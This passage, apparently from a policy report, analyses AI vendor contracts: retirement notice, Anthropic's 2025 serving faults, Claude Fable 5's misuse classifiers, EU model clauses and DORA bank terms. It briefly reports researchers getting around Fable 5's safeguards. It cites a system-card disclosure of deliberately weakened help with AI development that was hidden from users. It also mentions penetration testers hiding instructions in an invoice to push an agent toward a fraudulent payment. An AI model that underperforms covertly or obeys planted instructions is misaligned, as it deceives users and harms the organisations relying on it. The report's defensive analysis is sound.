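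Customers of cloud platforms may not get an email about a model's retirement. Anthropic emails customers using a retiring model on its own API, but advises cloud customers to check which retirement dates apply to them. Amazon and Google set their own dates for some Claude services, while Anthropic's dates apply on Microsoft's Foundry. A buyer who uses a cloud platform should therefore specify in the contract which company must send the notice.

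OpenAI's published minimum notice periods are longer, but it doesn't always seem to follow them. On October 14, 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions on January 14, 2027. Six months' notice should apparently have applied, because the models' names don't mark them as previews or specialised variants. OpenAI gave no safety or compliance reason for the shorter period in its announcement. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

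Whether OpenAI owed that notice under its contracts is debatable. The minimums appear in its developer documentation, so a customer could argue that the documentation warranty requires OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 running until April. OpenAI would reply that the warranty covers what a service does while it is available, and that the agreement allows updates. OpenAI could also change the documentation. An August 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* doesn't put image models in the three-month category, but the current version does. OpenAI gave users of gpt-image-1.5 six months' notice in June, and users of its successor, gpt-image-2, three months' notice in November.

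A buyer can avoid the argument by copying the six-month minimum into the order form. The blog post's author thinks enterprise buyers can get twelve months, but gives no examples. They also think vendors will almost never promise to keep a model available indefinitely. This is plausible because Anthropic says the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in proportion to the number available. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown date.

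### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other models from consumer ChatGPT accounts. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted that there was no deprecation period and that existing GPT-4o chats would open in GPT-5. After complaints, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back, and by August 12 all paid users had it again. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

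That notice came on January 29, 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on February 13. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could still use it in custom GPTs until April 3, according to OpenAI's help page.

API customers had much more time, because the August 2025 removal didn't affect them. In February 2026, OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version meant to match ChatGPT, after giving three months' notice. Two dated versions of GPT-4o will stay available until January 2027, 17 months after the model first disappeared from ChatGPT. So two departments of one company could have had very different experiences if one used GPT-4o through the API and the other through ChatGPT.

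A contract clause requiring 90 days' notice for both ChatGPT and the API would have kept GPT-4o in a business customer's ChatGPT workspace until April 29, 2026. The clause would have to name ChatGPT, because OpenAI's published minimum notice periods apply only to the API. The customer's standard right to end the contract after a loss of functionality would probably not have helped, since OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with more capable models.

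### The faults in Claude in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers worsened in August and early September 2025. The first fault began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of that model's requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic then raised that share, which peaked at 16% on August 31.

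Two more faults followed in late August. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The other occurred when a change to how Claude selects each word exposed a bug in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. The bug could exclude the most likely next word. Anthropic confirmed that it had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected other models were affected too.

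Pinning a version wouldn't have protected a customer, because the faults were in the systems that ran the models. A customer's own tests could also have missed them. A weekly set of 300 questions would have contained only two or three affected requests at the 0.8% rate, but about 48 at the peak rate. Anthropic's tests didn't catch the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users were complaining about.

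Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. Anthropic first posted to its public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 9, after fixing two of the faults. It said on September 12 that it had found the root causes, and published the full explanation on September 17.

Vendors can't give advance notice of an accidental fault, but a contract can require notice within 72 hours of confirming one. Such a clause would have brought the first notice forward by only a few days, since Anthropic identified the stray-character fault and reversed the change behind it on September 2. Requiring more detail in the notice would have helped more. Anthropic published overall percentages, but an insurer that had used Claude to review claims on August 31 needed to know which claims to check again. The clause should require the vendor to identify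 the customer's affected requests if its records allow, and otherwise the models and hours affected. It should also require the vendor to say whether the fault changed how often the model refused dangerous requests, which Anthropic didn't address in its explanation.

### Claude Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 with separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check requests for possible misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic announced this at launch, said it would tell users whenever it happened, and estimated that it would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A drug company would have seen a much higher rate, because the classifiers flagged most requests about biology and chemistry.

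The switch worked differently for companies that built their own software on the API. According to Anthropic's help page, these customers must set up a replacement model themselves. Otherwise, the API returns an empty answer labelled as a refusal, with a status code that means the request succeeded, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. Software that checks only for error codes could treat the empty answer as a real one.

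The switch also made tests harder to interpret. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Evaluators who didn't search the logs could have credited Fable 5 with answers that Opus 4.8 had written.

A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card revealed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI models (Fortune, 2026). Willison (2026) quotes the passage as saying that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". After researchers and developers objected, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make them visible. Willison reported that, from that week, flagged requests would be visibly rerouted to Opus 4.8.

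A clause that requires only "notice" might have achieved nothing, because Anthropic could have argued that the system card gave customers notice on launch day. The buyer needs a marker in each affected answer, showing that a safeguard limited it or that another model wrote it. Vendors may worry that markers help attackers map the filters, but a marker doesn't have to reveal what triggered the filter. Anthropic would find it hard to call the requirement unworkable, since it already provided markers for its other safeguards and extended them to this one within days.

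A bigger disruption, which no notice clause could have prevented, followed on June 12. Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

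Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic had announced the day before. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, though it didn't say how many more. A clause requiring test results would have given a software company that figure, so it could judge whether the model was still worth using for its work.

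Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6, according to its help page. This was at least the third time in two months that the company had changed the model's safeguards, and the model kept the same name throughout. A customer who tested Fable 5 in its first week would have had to repeat some tests after each change.

### When long notice is dangerous

Suppose a customer's contract had required 60 days' notice of any change to Fable 5's filters. Anthropic announced the stricter classifier on June 30, so it couldn't have applied the classifier to that customer's requests until August 29. Until then, it would have had to leave a known weakness open or keep the customer off the model. The delay might have done little harm, because Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. But the contract also has to work for later weaknesses, which may be far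 more serious.

Long notice before a retirement can also keep a riskier model in use. Fortune (2026) reports that critics found a version of GPT-4o too agreeable, and that OpenAI gave a newer model more safeguards to detect possible health concerns. One critic cited by VentureBeat thought GPT-4o was fundamentally unsafe because it mirrored users' emotions and reinforced delusions. A few more months of GPT-4o would probably do little harm in a tool that summarises invoices, but could do much more in a companionship app, whose operator might want to keep the model because users are attached to it.

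A vendor's discretion also has drawbacks. OpenAI allows itself to shorten its notice periods for "safety or compliance concerns", which it doesn't define. The August 2026 version of its policy promised as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but the current version omits that promise. Without a definition, a vendor that wanted to free up computing capacity could justify short notice by citing a minor safety improvement in the replacement model.

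The best compromise is to require advance notice of changes that weaken protection and allow notice afterwards for changes that strengthen it. The contract should also treat the model and its filters separately, so that a customer could keep a pinned version of the model for months while the vendor tightened the filters overnight. Tighter filters wouldn't help if the model itself were dangerous, so the vendor would still need the power to withdraw it.

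### A clause with an emergency exception

The table sets out notice periods that a buyer could propose.

| Change | Ordinary notice | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring a pinned version | 180 days before | Within 72 hours after |
| Pointing an alias at another version | 30 days before | Within 72 hours after |
| Materially weakening a safeguard | 30 days before | No exception |
| Strengthening a safeguard | Within 72 hours after | The same |
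| Sending requests to another model or limiting answers | 30 days before, and a marker in each affected answer | Within 72 hours after, with the same marker |
| An unplanned fault | Within 72 hours of confirming it | The same |

If a stricter filter reroutes requests, the vendor should be able to follow the rule for strengthening a safeguard, as long as it marks each affected answer. Otherwise the 30-day rule would delay the changes the clause is meant to allow.

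The emergency exception might read: "Vendor may act without advance notice if it reasonably believes that waiting would create a serious risk of injury, cyberattack or model theft, or if the law requires immediate action. Vendor will explain its reasons in writing within 72 hours, unless the law forbids this. Cost, lack of capacity and product strategy are not emergencies." A senior officer should sign the explanation. The exception should lapse after 30 days unless the officer confirms that the danger continues. If it lapses, the vendor would have to restore the old version for the rest of the notice period.

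The buyer also needs a way to tell whether a change weakens a safeguard. The vendor could run the same tests before and after the change and report the share of dangerous requests blocked and the share of harmless requests refused. Narrowing a filter that blocks too much legitimate biology research wouldn't count as weakening it if the filter still stopped the dangerous requests. The vendor should send the results with any advance notice, or within 14 days of an emergency change. It could keep the test questions secret, since publishing them would help people evade the filters. The buyer should be able to run the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days, unless the old one is too dangerous to keep running.

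The customer could end the contract within 60 days of receiving the results if the new version performed worse by more than an agreed margin on either measure, or if the vendor hadn't given the required notice. The customer would get a refund of prepaid fees and owe no further minimum commitment. It should also be able to leave if the vendor never sends the results, with the 60 days running from the date they were due.

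After an emergency withdrawal, the contract could pause the customer's minimum commitment, as it could during a suspension, and let the customer leave only after 30 days without an acceptable replacement. Under these terms, in June 2026, a customer that used only Fable 5 and had committed to $1.2 million a year would have had about $62,000 of its commitment paused over the 19 days, but couldn't have left.

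Anthropic would probably object most to the 180 days, which is three times its current minimum. The buyer could limit the requirement to versions it has listed in the order form and is using, or accept 120 days if the vendor offers dedicated capacity for the remaining 60 at a price fixed in advance.

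## Model contract clauses and whether private buyers use them

Model clauses are ready-made contract wording that a public body or association publishes for others to adopt. They could spare each buyer the cost of drafting its own safety terms, and a vendor may find it harder to dismiss wording that many customers propose. The EU has published one of the most detailed sets for AI, but that set was written for public bodies, and there is little evidence that companies use it.

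### The EU clauses

Jeroen Naves, of the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken, drafted the original clauses, which appeared in September 2023 (Naves, 2023, *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence*). A network of public buyers supported by the European Commission released an update on March 5, 2025. The update consists of a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI and a commentary (European Commission, *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*). High-risk uses under the EU's AI Act include sorting job applications and scoring borrowers.

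Buyers attach the clauses to their main contract as a schedule. The Commission calls them a working document, not its official position, and says users are fully responsible for them. A buyer therefore can't tell a vendor that the EU has endorsed their wording.

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) starts with risk management. Before delivery, the supplier must identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and under foreseeable misuse. It must then test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance and document the results. It must keep the documents up to date throughout the contract and give the buyer each new version without delay.

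The technical documents must let the buyer or an outsider check whether the system complies. They include test logs and signed, dated test reports. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it safely.

The buyer may audit the supplier once a calendar year or after a substantial modification, itself or through an independent auditor. The supplier must make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer can publish the conclusions and set a reasonable deadline for fixing any defects. The buyer pays for the auditor, plus a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach.

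The light version, which the Commission has also published in Swedish as *Standardavtalsklausuler för offentlig upphandling av AI-system utan hög risk* (2025), keeps most of these duties but drops the audit. The supplier must still provide, on request, any information needed to show that it complies. The light version also requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions to the people they affect, and to cooperate if the buyer assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights. Both duties are optional in the full version, probably because the AI Act has its own rules on these subjects for many high-risk systems.

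### What is missing for a frontier model

The table compares the EU clauses with the five demands.

| Demand | Full version | Light version | Main gap for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety framework | A risk management system for the product delivered | The same | Nothing on unreleased models or other customers' use |
| Report safety incidents | Notice when the supplier corrects a breach of the clauses | The same | No deadline in hours, and no express duty to report theft or loss of control |
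| Admit outside evaluators | A yearly audit, or one after a substantial modification | Information on request | No required tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Give notice of model changes | Updated documents and a new conformity assessment, which the supplier does itself | Updated documents | No advance notice, and no right to keep the old version |
| Release the customer | The supplier is in default if it misses the deadline for fixing defects found in an audit | No specific right | No refund or release from a minimum commitment |

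Most of the gaps exist because the clauses cover a particular system used for a particular purpose. Suppose a city buys an assistant built on Claude to answer letters about parking fines. The supplier would have to consider whether the assistant might misstate the law or treat some residents unfairly, but not whether a stranger could use the same model, through another company's product, to plan a cyberattack.

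The supplier also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a buyer would need to add a measurable standard, as it would with a vendor's own safety framework.

The model clauses also define a substantial modification too narrowly, as a change after delivery that affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's intended purpose. If a vendor loosened a filter on questions about pathogens, an assistant that answers letters about parking would still answer them exactly as before, and the vendor could argue that the change was not substantial. A private buyer could instead tie the definition to agreed test results.

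Other clauses require more than a frontier vendor would accept. The supplier must hand over the latest version of its own and third parties' data sets on request, unless an annex provides otherwise. A software company that builds on Claude doesn't have Anthropic's training data, and Anthropic would be very unlikely to release it. Under an optional clause, the duty to explain the system's decisions also covers its source code. The audit clause would also let every customer send people into the vendor's offices each year.

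The clause on corrective action is the easiest to borrow. It applies as soon as the supplier "has reason to consider" that the system doesn't conform, so the supplier can't wait for proof. The supplier must then correct the problem immediately and inform the buyer. A company could turn this into a decent safety term by adding a list of safeguards and a 72-hour deadline.

### Clauses from other bodies

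The Open Contracting Partnership, a nonprofit that works on public procurement, lists several other sets in *Contract clauses*. The Australian government's clauses are for its own agencies. The GovAI Coalition, which is unrelated to the research organisation GovAI, has a template vendor agreement for American public agencies, mostly local ones. A company can borrow from either, but it would have to remove wording that assumes the buyer is a government.

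In 2024 the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association for technology lawyers, published a longer set, *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses*. It uses the AI Act's own categories, such as "provider", instead of those of public procurement, so it should suit companies as well as public bodies. It has separate sections on suspension events, termination events and third-party suppliers. The EU clauses leave exit terms almost entirely to the main contract, so a buyer who starts with them could look to the SCL set for exit wording.

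Japan's economy ministry wrote its 2025 checklist for businesses, including those that use general-purpose AI services. It lists points to check in a contract but doesn't provide model wording. It focuses on what the vendor may do with the customer's data and who may use the outputs. These points mainly protect the customer, so the checklist is among the least useful of these sets for protecting the public, even though it is the one most clearly aimed at private buyers.

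### What the AI Act requires model developers to share

The AI Act gives some private buyers a stronger starting point because it places duties on model developers whether or not a customer negotiates for them. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that build AI systems on those models. The information should help those companies understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own legal duties.

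An insurer that builds a claims assistant on OpenAI's API would normally qualify, but one that only gives its staff ChatGPT accounts probably wouldn't, because it isn't building a system. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, adds a commitment to keep this documentation current, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

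The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A customer that never receives the documentation can therefore complain to the AI Office, which costs much less than arbitration.

Article 25(4) goes further for high-risk systems by requiring a written agreement between the company that provides such a system and the supplier of a model used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply with the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* includes a 2026 amendment that expressly names AI models, so a frontier vendor can hardly argue that the paragraph doesn't cover it. Open-source suppliers are generally exempt unless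 they supply a general-purpose model.

A recruitment company that builds a tool on Claude to rank job applicants could ask Anthropic for a signed list of what it will disclose. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that such a list might include known risks, the scope of testing, events that could worsen performance, security weaknesses and relevant updates. It also suggests that suppliers disclose serious incidents connected to their product, including those in other companies' systems. The recruitment company might then learn that a rival's tool, built on the same model, had been rejecting older applicants.

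Schnurr argues that suppliers may refuse requests that aren't necessary for a specific duty under the Act, so the recruitment company could probably get results on bias and accuracy, but not on whether Claude helps people make weapons. He also thinks that only a supplier with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system should have to comply. A company that buys Claude through Amazon might therefore have to ask Amazon, which would have to get the answers from Anthropic.

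Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, unless their conduct showed that they knew of and accepted such a use. Article 25 gives this exemption to the original provider of a system that someone else makes high-risk, but its fourth paragraph contains no such exemption. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells access to models and would benefit from a narrow reading. Even on Schnurr's reading, Anthropic would struggle to deny that it accepts high-risk uses, because its usage policy allows Claude to help with hiring and credit decisions under set conditions.

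### Delayed duties and missing model terms

Article 25 allows the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it doesn't appear to have issued any by early December 2026. The Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. It has also published non-binding terms for other technology contracts in its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*.

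Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the start date of the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring has also moved, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start in 2028. The delay didn't affect Article 53.

Even if a vendor says that an Article 25 agreement can wait, a recruitment company signing a three-year order form in January 2027 should ask for the list of information before it signs. The contract should require delivery by September 2027 and let the company leave without paying the remaining commitment if the vendor doesn't deliver. The order form will bind the company for about two years after the duties begin. If the company waits until late 2027 to ask, it will already owe the minimum commitment and have lost much of its bargaining power.

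### Evidence of use

Lawyers and professional associations have recommended the EU clauses to companies. Cooley's *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU* describes them as a practical tool for private organisations that buy or sell AI. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* treats them as a library that companies can pick from to address particular risks. This advice shows that specialists consider the clauses useful to companies, but it does not show whether companies have signed them.

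The evidence that public bodies use the clauses is also indirect. The Commission has translated them, which makes them easier for national and local buyers to attach to tenders, but that doesn't show that any buyer has. Public buyers often have to publish their tenders and signed contracts, so a count of those that cite the clauses would show whether they use the clauses, but measuring private use would take a survey.

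There are better signs that AI Act terms of some kind are reaching contracts with smaller suppliers. The AI software company Unless publishes a contract appendix that divides the Act's duties between itself and its customers (Unless' *EU AI Act compliance*). Каприця (2026), in *ШІ у вашому продукті*, a lawyer's guide for Ukrainian companies with European clients, warns that those clients will pass their own duties under the Act on to suppliers by contract. Neither shows that anyone has adopted the EU's model wording.

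Even this kind of indirect evidence is missing for frontier vendors. The available public-sector contracts with OpenAI are from American bodies, which had no particular reason to use European clauses. Unpublished European contracts might contain some of these clauses.

### Why companies may not use them

Bargaining power is probably the main obstacle for private buyers. A public body running a tender can make its clauses a condition of bidding, and a small supplier will usually accept them. A company buying from OpenAI or Anthropic normally starts from the vendor's agreement and has to justify every change. Schnurr also warns that differences in power and information may prevent the two sides from settling everything by contract.

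The clauses are also hard to fit into the rest of a contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds the commentary unhelpful on this point. A company that attached the clauses to OpenAI's agreement would have to rank them above the service terms, resolve their conflicts with OpenAI's confidentiality rules, and decide whether the liability cap applied. For example, the right to publish audit conclusions would contradict OpenAI's rule that its audit reports stay confidential.

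For off-the-shelf products, the Open Contracting Partnership recommends comparing the vendor's standard terms with the buyer's requirements to find gaps, and warns that unrealistic demands can prolong or wreck a negotiation. A private buyer would do well to use the EU clauses as a checklist for this comparison, then ask a frontier vendor for two or three short additions to the order form. The corrective-action clause and the Article 25 list are good candidates, because the first requires no access to the vendor's premises and the law will soon require the second for high-risk uses.

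## Terms the law requires in European banks' contracts

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to obtain terms from their technology suppliers that other companies can only request. The law aims to keep financial services running when technology fails. Some of the required terms, including rights to audit the supplier and end the contract, resemble the five demands.

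The bank is mainly responsible for getting these terms. A vendor that refuses them probably breaks no law, but the bank can't lawfully sign a contract without them. Every bank therefore has to ask for the same terms, and none can gain by accepting the vendor's standard agreement while its rivals insist on the required terms. Companies that want safety terms from a vendor normally lack this kind of coordination.

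### Which contracts DORA covers

According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, DORA applies to twenty kinds of financial company, from banks and insurers to stock exchanges and crowdfunding platforms. It exempts some smaller firms, such as small and medium-sized insurance brokers. It covers almost any digital service that the regulated companies buy on an ongoing basis, which would include ChatGPT accounts and API access to Claude.

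The strictest terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important function". A function qualifies if its disruption or failure would materially harm the company's finances, the continuity of its services, or its compliance with its licence or financial law. A bank that uses Claude to tidy up meeting notes could go a week without Claude and suffer little harm. If the bank uses Claude to screen payments for fraud, an outage could delay customers' payments or let fraudulent ones through, so that function probably qualifies.

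The required terms thus depend on what the bank uses a model for, not on how dangerous the model is. One bank could have full audit rights over a model while another, using the same model for marketing copy, has almost none. The bank itself decides whether a function is critical, and it has some reason to decide that one isn't, because it must tell its supervisor about any contract it plans for a critical function.

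### What the contracts must contain

The table sets DORA's main contract terms, from Articles 28 and 30, against the five demands.

| Demand | Required for every service | Added for critical or important functions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the safety framework | Protection of data | Suitable security measures and tested contingency plans |
| Report safety incidents | Help with an incident related to the service, free or at a price set in advance | Notice of any development that might materially affect the vendor's ability to provide the service |
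| Admit outside evaluators | Cooperation with the bank's supervisors | Access, inspection and audit by the bank, its appointee or a supervisor, and participation in simulated attacks on the bank |
| Give notice of model changes | Service descriptions, including updates to them | Notice periods and precise performance targets |
| Release the customer | A right to terminate in four situations | A transition period during which the service continues |

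The bank must be able to terminate the contract if the vendor significantly breaches the law or its terms, or if the bank's monitoring reveals circumstances that could alter how the service performs. It must also be able to terminate if there is evidence of weaknesses in how the vendor manages technology risk, or if the contract stops supervisors from overseeing the bank effectively.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement falls short of this because it gives a bank no general right to end the contract over weak risk management or at its supervisor's request. The agreement also provides a yearly security audit report, which is much less than a right to inspect. Anthropic's online terms cover all four situations because they let a customer end the contract at any time. But they also let Anthropic end it on thirty days' notice, which would be hard to reconcile with an adequate transition period for a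 payment-screening system.

Both vendors' contracts include web pages as part of the agreement, so they also may not satisfy Article 30(1), which requires the full contract to be in one written document that the parties can keep. A bank would at least want to attach dated copies of those pages and specify when a revision binds the bank.

### How far the terms reach into safety

The right to leave over weak risk management may be the most useful for safety, because the bank can use it without having suffered a loss. A bank could have cited the warning signs that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion as an "evidenced weakness" in OpenAI's handling of technology risk. OpenAI would have replied that the failure happened in a research test and didn't affect the service the bank was buying. DORA's wording favours the bank because it covers weaknesses in the vendor's "overall" risk management,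 although it particularly emphasises data.

DORA requires contracts to let a bank leave after the vendor commits a significant breach of "applicable laws", and it doesn't limit these to financial law or laws about the service. If a contract copied that wording, a serious violation of California's SB 53 might let a European bank leave, even if the violation involved a model the bank had never used. Section D.1 of Anthropic's standard terms is narrower than DORA's wording.

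A bank can't make much use of either right if leaving is too expensive. Article 28 of DORA requires that the bank can terminate in four situations, but it doesn't cancel the bank's minimum commitment. The law firm TLT advises financial companies to obtain termination rights they can use "without penalty if regulators require it", which would help in only one of those situations. The order form should cancel the commitment in all four. The EU's Data Act, which has separate rules on switching cloud providers, may also limit some charges.

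The duty to report developments would have covered little of what happened at Hugging Face, because OpenAI could still provide its service. It would cover a theft of model weights only if the theft threatened the service, for example because the vendor was about to take the model offline. A bank could extend the duty by listing weight theft and loss of control as reportable developments.

Performance targets are more promising. For critical functions, DORA requires "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets", and the bank can propose what to measure. For example, it could require its customer-service assistant to refuse at least 98% of a fixed set of requests for help with fraud. If a new version or a loosened filter lowered the rate to 90%, the vendor would have missed the agreed service level and would have to fix the problem without undue delay. This would protect the public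 as well as the bank, at least from the kinds of misuse that the bank can justify testing for.

The contract must give the bank or its appointee "unrestricted" rights of access and inspection, and other contract terms and policies must not limit their effective use. A vendor could hardly rely on its usage policy, which restricts safety testing, to keep the auditors out. But these audit rights exist so that the bank can monitor the vendor's performance of the service. An auditor could reasonably ask whether a coding model inserts flaws into the bank's software. Whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, or why the vendor chose a particular training method, has much less to do with the service, and models that the vendor uses only internally have even less to do with it.

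Simulated attacks have a similar limit. Supervisors select some financial companies for threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attacks on a company's live systems. If such a company uses a model for a critical function, its contract must require the vendor to take part. Testers might hide instructions in an invoice to see whether an agent will approve a fraudulent payment. They would learn whether criminals could manipulate the model to harm the bank, but not whether criminals could use it to attack others, such as a hospital.

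Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) reports that regulators expect financial companies to strengthen their prevention, detection and management of cyber risk because of frontier AI. A bank could therefore argue that tests of a model's hacking ability are relevant to its own security, since attackers may use the same model. That is a good reason for the vendor to agree to such tests, but DORA doesn't require the bank to obtain them.

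### A test of the exit plan

A contract can't guarantee continued service when the law forbids it, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows. If a bank had been using the model for a critical function, its contract would have required Anthropic to continue service during a transition period. Anthropic could not have done so without violating US export controls.

The bank's exit plan would have helped more. DORA requires financial companies to identify alternatives for critical functions, plan how to move to them and test the plan. A bank that had already run its payment screening on a second vendor's model could have switched quickly instead of waiting for Fable 5 to return.

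A tested alternative also strengthens the bank's position in negotiations, because the vendor would find it harder to dismiss a threat to leave. Any large buyer could prepare in the same way without a law or the vendor's consent.

### What vendors offer banks

Several technology companies have prepared standard documents for DORA. Microsoft publishes a document that maps its contracts to Article 30 and to the EU's technical standard on subcontracting. Salesforce customers can request a "DORA-ready" financial services addendum. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, signs DORA addenda with eligible customers and has commissioned an outside audit that those customers can rely on.

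OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish a DORA addendum, though they may sign one privately. A European bank that buys directly from either company needs a contract with at least the basic terms. The Spanish bank BBVA, for example, uses ChatGPT Enterprise, so OpenAI has very likely agreed to those terms; otherwise BBVA would have a compliance problem. It is unclear whether OpenAI has also accepted the stricter terms for critical functions, because a bank can start with uses that don't need them.

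The vendors' published data addenda can't replace the terms DORA requires, because they don't cover continuity or exit. But under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), Anthropic may amend the addendum only as far as changes in data protection law require, and must give reasonable notice. A bank could ask for the same limit on changes to its DORA terms, which Anthropic could otherwise change under its general power to update its agreement.

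Two smaller AI companies do publish their terms. CodeRabbit's *DORA Addendum*, for a tool that reviews software code, has a table showing where it meets each requirement of Article 30(2), which lists the terms required for every service. DeepL's *DORA Addendum*, for a translation service, works with the main agreement and the data addendum to meet Article 30. DeepL assumes customers won't use the service for critical functions, and it doesn't let them audit its subcontractors directly. A bank that relied on DeepL to translate legally required notices to customers might need stronger terms.

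The exclusion of subcontractors matters even more when a bank buys a frontier model through another company, which can't itself give an auditor access to the developer's offices and records. DORA requires the contract to state whether the supplier may subcontract a critical function and on what conditions. The bank could use those conditions to require audit and notice rights against the model developer. It would need to do this before signing, because the developer would have no obligation to the bank afterwards.

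A bank that buys a model through a cloud provider should also check whether the provider's financial-services terms cover that model. An addendum that covers "the cloud services" may not cover a model that another company delivers, as Anthropic does with Claude on the cloud marketplaces.

### Which suppliers are officially critical

DORA also lets European supervisors directly oversee the most important suppliers. The three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the authorities began with the registers in which financial companies record their technology contracts. The criteria include how many important institutions depend on a supplier, whether they use it for critical functions, and how easily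 they could replace it. Supervisors also count indirect use, so a model developer can qualify through banks that buy its models from another supplier.

The list of 19 suppliers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. Google also develops frontier models, but the supervisors designated its cloud business. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list.

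Officials at a Paris conference on December 2, 2026, indicated that dedicated AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining, but the officials gave no timetable. A supplier can apply for designation, and the authorities must decide within six months.

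A company might volunteer for supervision because designation could reassure banks. Big suppliers have not publicly resisted being designated. FStech's *EU names 19 ‘critical’ tech providers under DORA* reports that Google Cloud welcomed its designation and that Microsoft said it was committed to complying with European law. AWS called its designation a key milestone in the EU's implementation of DORA.

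A lead overseer can demand information from a designated supplier, inspect it and make recommendations. As a last resort, national supervisors can order financial companies to stop using the supplier's service until it deals with a risk the overseer has identified. No single customer has comparable power, because such an order could make a vendor lose many large accounts at once.

The overseer's remit is still mostly about continuity. It covers the security, availability and quality of services, the physical security of data centres, risk management, and prompt reporting of incidents to financial companies. Better security and governance could make model theft less likely, but the remit does not expressly require an assessment of whether a model could help with a biological attack or evade its developer's control.

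Another limit is that some vendors are based outside the EU. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report that supervisors' control over US cloud providers may be limited even though the list includes some of their EU subsidiaries. The same could apply to a model developer. Under OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), customers in the European Economic Area deal with OpenAI Ireland, but other parts of the group make the training and testing decisions that a safety term would cover.

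### American and British supervisors

Supervisors in the US and UK rely more on guidance. In 2023 the main US banking regulators jointly listed audit rights, incident notices and termination among the subjects a bank should consider when negotiating with a supplier. This guidance doesn't have the force of law, so a US bank has weaker grounds than a European one for refusing a vendor's standard terms. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority was firmer in a 2021 statement. It expects contracts for important outsourced services to include audit, access and exit rights, and it accepts audits that several firms share. Neither the US regulators nor the UK authority asks for tests of dangerous capabilities in these documents. However, supervisors are now looking more closely at AI. *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report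 that supervisors have been questioning banks about agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks. European and British authorities also agreed in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, Business Quarter reports.

### What other buyers can borrow

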